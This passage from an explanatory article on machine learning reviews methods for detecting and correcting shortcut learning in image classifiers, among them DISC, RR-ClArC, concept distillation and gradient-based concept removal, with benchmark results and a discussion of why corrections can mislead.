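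The gain on MetaShift is hard to interpret. The test pictures form only two groups, cats and dogs, both shown with shelves, so the test contains no dogs on beds. Neither class appeared with shelves in training. Ordinary training with data augmentation, such as random changes to the pictures, matched DISC's average accuracy of 75.5%, but its worst-group accuracy was 65.7%. DISC therefore made about as many errors as training with augmentation but spread them more evenly between cats and dogs. This could result from weakening the link with beds or from a general shift towards answering "cat" or "dog" more often.

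On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues also gave extra weight to pictures from the rare groups, which requires knowing the backgrounds. In their comparison, the extra weight alone raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 76.2%, half of the total gain.

### How a score can be worse than guessing

The ISIC results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher melanoma score than a randomly chosen benign lesion, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

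A lower value means that the classifier tends to rank the lesions backwards. This can happen on ISIC because each test set reverses the correlations in its training set. Suppose a classifier has learned to look only for rulers, because they accompany most melanomas in training. In the test set, rulers appear next to 20% of the melanomas and 80% of the benign lesions. The melanoma gets the higher score only if it has a ruler and the benign lesion doesn't, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of pairs. Another 32% of pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 4% + 16% = 20%.

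A network that ignored the artefacts but knew nothing about melanoma would score 50%. The 36.4% from ordinary training therefore suggests that the network relied heavily on them. DISC's 55.1% is good evidence of less reliance on them, but it would still be very poor for a diagnostic tool.

### What random concepts achieve

To test how much the choice of concepts matters, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with random concepts. In a second version, they computed the sensitivities once from an ordinarily trained network and kept them fixed. A third version still used the sensitivities but, instead of blending, gave less weight to training pictures that lay far along the sensitive concept directions.

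| Version | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | ISIC (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1% | 63.7% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Random concepts | 64.5% | 85.9% | 32.1% | 49.3% |
| Fixed sensitivities | 68.3% | 86.5% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Lower weights | 62.5% | 81.4% | 32.0% | 35.9% |
| Full DISC | 72.6% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 55.1% |

(The full method's result on MetaShift is 0.9 points lower here than in the main comparison. Wu and colleagues give no margins of error for these tests.)

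On ISIC, random concepts produced 12.9 of the 18.7 points of improvement, or about 70%, so most of the rise from 36.4% to 55.1% did not depend on finding the right concepts. Random concepts produced less than a quarter of the improvement on MetaShift, and on FMoW they produced none.

Some of these random concepts were relevant, though. For Waterbirds, 27 of the 85 available concepts came from nature, mostly scenery such as "forest" and "lake". A random choice would often have added scenery to the pictures, which may have weakened the real shortcut. The gap between random concepts and full DISC could therefore understate the value of the sensitivities. It is also unclear whether the random version kept DISC's assignment of concepts to classes. If it didn't, part of the gap comes from blending concepts into the right class rather than from choosing the right concepts.

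The fixed sensitivities are the closest to what an auditor would get from a finished classifier. They clearly beat random concepts only on MetaShift, and did slightly worse on FMoW and ISIC. One possible reason is that correcting the most sensitive concepts could strengthen the network's reliance on others, which Wu and colleagues found on those two sets. Another is that DISC sensitivity depends on the network's errors, and a finished network makes few errors on its training pictures.

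### Penalising the sensitivity itself

A more direct correction is to train the classifier not to respond to the concept. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, do this with a method called RR-ClArC, short for Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation. They fine-tune a trained network for 10 epochs and add a penalty to its usual loss. With *h* for the rest of the network after the chosen layer, *a* for a picture's activations and *v* for the concept direction, the penalty is

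λ(∇*h*(*a*) · *v*)².

The quantity in brackets is the directional sensitivity. Squaring it gives sensitivities of 2 and −2 the same penalty, so flipping the sign alone doesn't reduce the penalty. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

When there are several classes, Dreyer and colleagues give each logit a random plus or minus sign, add the logits up, and penalise the sensitivity of the sum. If all the signs were positive, a concept that raised one logit and lowered another by the same amount would not be penalised. They also freeze every layer up to the one where they learned the direction, because changing those layers could make the direction represent something else.

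They tested the method on three planted shortcuts and a natural one. In X-rays of children's hands, they brightened the images from one age group. In photographs of skin lesions, they hid a text message, barely visible to people, in the last few bits of the pixel values of some melanoma images. In ImageNet, they put a timestamp on half the pictures of tench, a kind of fish. The natural shortcut came from CelebA, where people with visible collars are rarely blonde.

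The table gives their results for a VGG-16 network. "With" means every test picture contains the suspect property, and "without" means the clean test set. The uncorrected network also had 10 more epochs of training, but without the penalty.

| Suspect property | Without, uncorrected | Without, corrected | With, uncorrected | With, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 78.8% | 78.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
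| Hidden message | 76.2% | 74.3% | 34.9% | 57.0% |
| Timestamp | 68.7% | 68.5% | 43.5% | 62.6% |
| Collar | 93.7% | 93.6% | 82.8% | 92.6% |

Accuracy rose only on pictures with the suspect property, whereas a general improvement would probably have raised it on pictures without the property too. This pattern is stronger evidence than a rise in accuracy alone. For the three planted shortcuts, the researchers added the property to the test pictures, so the gap between the two test sets measures the property's causal effect. Brightening the X-rays lowered the original network's accuracy by 29 points and the corrected network's by about 1.

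RR-ClArC had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on pictures with the property across all four image sets and three kinds of network. The correction sometimes lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. An EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points on skin photographs and 4.6 on portraits. Dreyer and colleagues expect some loss because a concept direction may also represent useful properties, which the penalty then suppresses.

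The planted shortcuts were unusually strong. The 2023 version of *From Hope to Safety* explains that the researchers also added timestamps to 0.1% of the pictures in every ImageNet class and relabelled them as tench, to make the networks more sensitive to timestamps. Natural correlations may be harder to correct.

### A better direction gives a better correction

The penalty works only if the direction represents the shortcut. In the earlier example with stripes and bright light, the sensitivity along a linear classifier's direction could be zero even though the logit depended on stripes. The penalty would then also be zero, so fine-tuning would not remove the shortcut.

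Dreyer and colleagues checked the directions for their planted shortcuts by adding the property to a picture and measuring how the activations changed. In VGG-16, the pattern direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while directions from support vector machines and regressions stayed below 0.6. For all three shortcuts, using the pattern direction in the penalty also gave the highest accuracy on pictures with the property.

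This comparison is a partial substitute for testing random directions. All the directions went through the same kind of fine-tuning, so extra training alone can't explain why the best-aligned direction worked best.

The direction also represents properties that may help the model recognise other classes. A timestamp is irrelevant to tench, but similar digits help to identify a digital clock or a scoreboard. An older method, P-ClArC, moves every picture along the concept direction to the average position of pictures without the artefact. This affects all classes, and it lowered accuracy for classes like "digital clock". Dreyer and colleagues avoided that loss by penalising only the tench logit's sensitivity to the direction.

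Their results also show why the TCAV score is a poor measure of whether a correction has worked. In an EfficientNet-B0, another older method raised accuracy on pictures with timestamps from 53.2% to 69.9%, but the timestamp's TCAV score fell only from 0.99 to 0.90. RR-ClArC reached a similar accuracy, 70.8%, with a TCAV score of 0.56. After the older method, the network may still have responded to timestamps in the same direction, but too weakly to change many answers.

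### Learning the direction in another network

A classifier with a shortcut may be a bad place to learn the direction for it. If every zero in the training set is red, the classifier may not represent "red" separately from "zero". Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, therefore learn the direction in a teacher, a separate network that has seen many more pictures, and use a small network to translate between the two activation spaces. They then fine-tune the classifier with the penalty

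|cos(∇*L*, *v*)|,

where ∇*L* is the gradient of a training loss with respect to the activations. The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so making all the gradients smaller doesn't reduce this penalty.

The experiment used handwritten digits, with a different colour for each digit in training and the colours reversed in the test. A classifier trained in the ordinary way got 0.1% of the test digits right. The penalty raised this to 41.8%, or to 27.0% when the concept direction was learned in the classifier itself. The full method, which adds a second penalty based on explanations of individual pictures, reached 50.9%.

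In another run, the teacher had been trained only on grey digits, so it couldn't have learned about colour. Accuracy still rose to 23.6%, so more than half of the improvement from 0.1% to 41.8% didn't depend on a teacher that had learned the concept. This is only a rough control, because the researchers had fitted the translation to the classifier's activations, which respond to colour.

Gupta and colleagues also report that the TCAV score for colour fell from 0.52 in the original network to 0.21 in the corrected one, and they treat the lower score as better. The test accuracies show that the original network relied on colour almost completely. But by the standard of Dreyer and colleagues, who aim for 0.5, it would seem almost unbiased and the corrected network biased against colour. The original score may have been near 0.5 because "colour" covered many colours, each of which supports one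 digit and counts against the others.

### Removing concepts from a finished network

Most of these corrections retrain the network, and all require someone to name the concepts first. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts in a trained classifier without retraining it or naming concepts first. They use only held-out pictures with ordinary class labels.

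They start with the pictures that the classifier assigns to one class, such as "waterbird", and cut them into patches. They collect the patches' activations at a late layer in a matrix *A*, and approximate it as

*A* ≈ *UW*ᵀ.

Each column of *W* is a concept direction, and *U* gives the amount of each concept in each patch. No number in *U* or *W* can be negative, so the method can only build a patch by adding concepts together. The Waterbirds experiment used 10 concepts per class. A person or a labelling program then has to work out what each concept represents from the patches that contain the most of it.

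To rank the concepts, they look at the classifier's mistakes. Suppose it takes a waterbird in a forest for a landbird. The picture already contains a waterbird, so what it lacks is probably water. If a landbird on a lake is mistaken for a waterbird, the water is probably what misled the classifier. For each mistake, Vitry and colleagues move the activations one step in the direction that lowers the loss,

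*a′* = *a* − *d*∇*L*,

where *d* is the size of the step. They then check which concepts have appeared or disappeared. The score averages two numbers: how often the step adds the concept to missed waterbirds, and how often it removes the concept from landbirds wrongly called waterbirds (in each case minus how often the opposite happens). If the step adds water to 8 of 10 missed waterbirds and removes it from 6 of 10 mislabelled landbirds, and never does the opposite, the score for "water" is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7.

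As with DISC sensitivity, a useful feature that is hidden in some pictures, such as a swimming bird's feet, can get a high score.

Vitry and colleagues flag every concept with a score above 0.55. They subtract these concepts from each picture's activations, then scale the activations back to their original length. As a control, they remove the same number of random concepts. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

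| Image set | Unchanged | Random concepts removed | Flagged concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 43.7% | 63.8% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 45.4% | 53.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 31.2% | 11.1% | 23.0% |

The Waterbirds result fits the reasoning at the start of this section well. Removing the flagged concepts, which mostly represented backgrounds such as bamboo and waves, raised accuracy by 17.9 points, while removing random concepts didn't help. But the researchers had chosen the threshold of 0.55 by comparing scores with the known backgrounds, so the test was not entirely blind. Accuracy also remained far below the roughly 90% that methods using background labels reach, although those figures come from a larger network.

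On CelebA, the task was to recognise blonde hair, and the known spurious property was gender. The experiment reused the settings from Waterbirds, which makes it a fairer test of discovery. The gain is less certain because the results for random concepts varied widely, with a reported error of 17.9 points. The flagged concepts matched gender only weakly and seemed to represent features such as hair length, lips and eye make-up, which may be partial clues to gender.

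Colored MNIST, another set of coloured digits, gave the opposite result. The flagged concepts matched the colours well, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy. The table gives the result for held-out pictures with the same colour bias as the training set, and accuracy fell further, to 15.0%, when the researchers used held-out pictures without the bias. They suspect that the colour directions also carried information about the digits' shapes. Removing random concepts lowered accuracy even more, so the flagged ones were at least less important for recognising the digits.

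### Why a correction can mislead

The CelebA and Colored MNIST results show that finding the right concept does not always go together with improving the classifier. On CelebA, removing concepts that only partly matched the known shortcut seemed to help, but on Colored MNIST, removing concepts that closely matched it made the classifier worse.

An improvement can't show which of several related concepts was responsible. DISC did almost as well on Waterbirds without "bamboo" and "forest" in its concept bank, because it could use similar concepts such as "canopy". An auditor who saw "canopy" at the top of the list and then a large improvement might wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on canopies in particular. Random concepts are a weak control for this, and a closely related concept, such as "grass" for "bamboo", would be better.

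A failed correction doesn't show that the concept was irrelevant either, because the correction method may be at fault. On skin photographs with the hidden message, P-ClArC lowered an EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 62.9% to 29.6%, while RR-ClArC raised it to 75.6%. Both methods used the pattern direction for the same planted shortcut. An auditor who had tried only P-ClArC could have concluded that the hidden message didn't matter.

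The network may also have a second shortcut that can cause the same mistakes on its own. Suppose a waterbird adds 1.5 points to the waterbird logit, while bamboo and trees behind it each add 2 points to the landbird logit. The landbird logit leads by 2.5 points. Removing the bamboo cuts the lead to 0.5, so the answer is still wrong and accuracy doesn't change. Removing both gives the waterbird logit a lead of 1.5. Tracking the logits as well as accuracy would reveal the effect of the bamboo.

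Retraining is also harder to interpret because the corrected classifier is a different network. DISC's better results show that training with blended pictures produces a network that relies less on certain properties, but not directly why the ordinarily trained network made its mistakes. Suppressing a concept in a frozen network tests that network itself, but it can produce activations that no real picture would.
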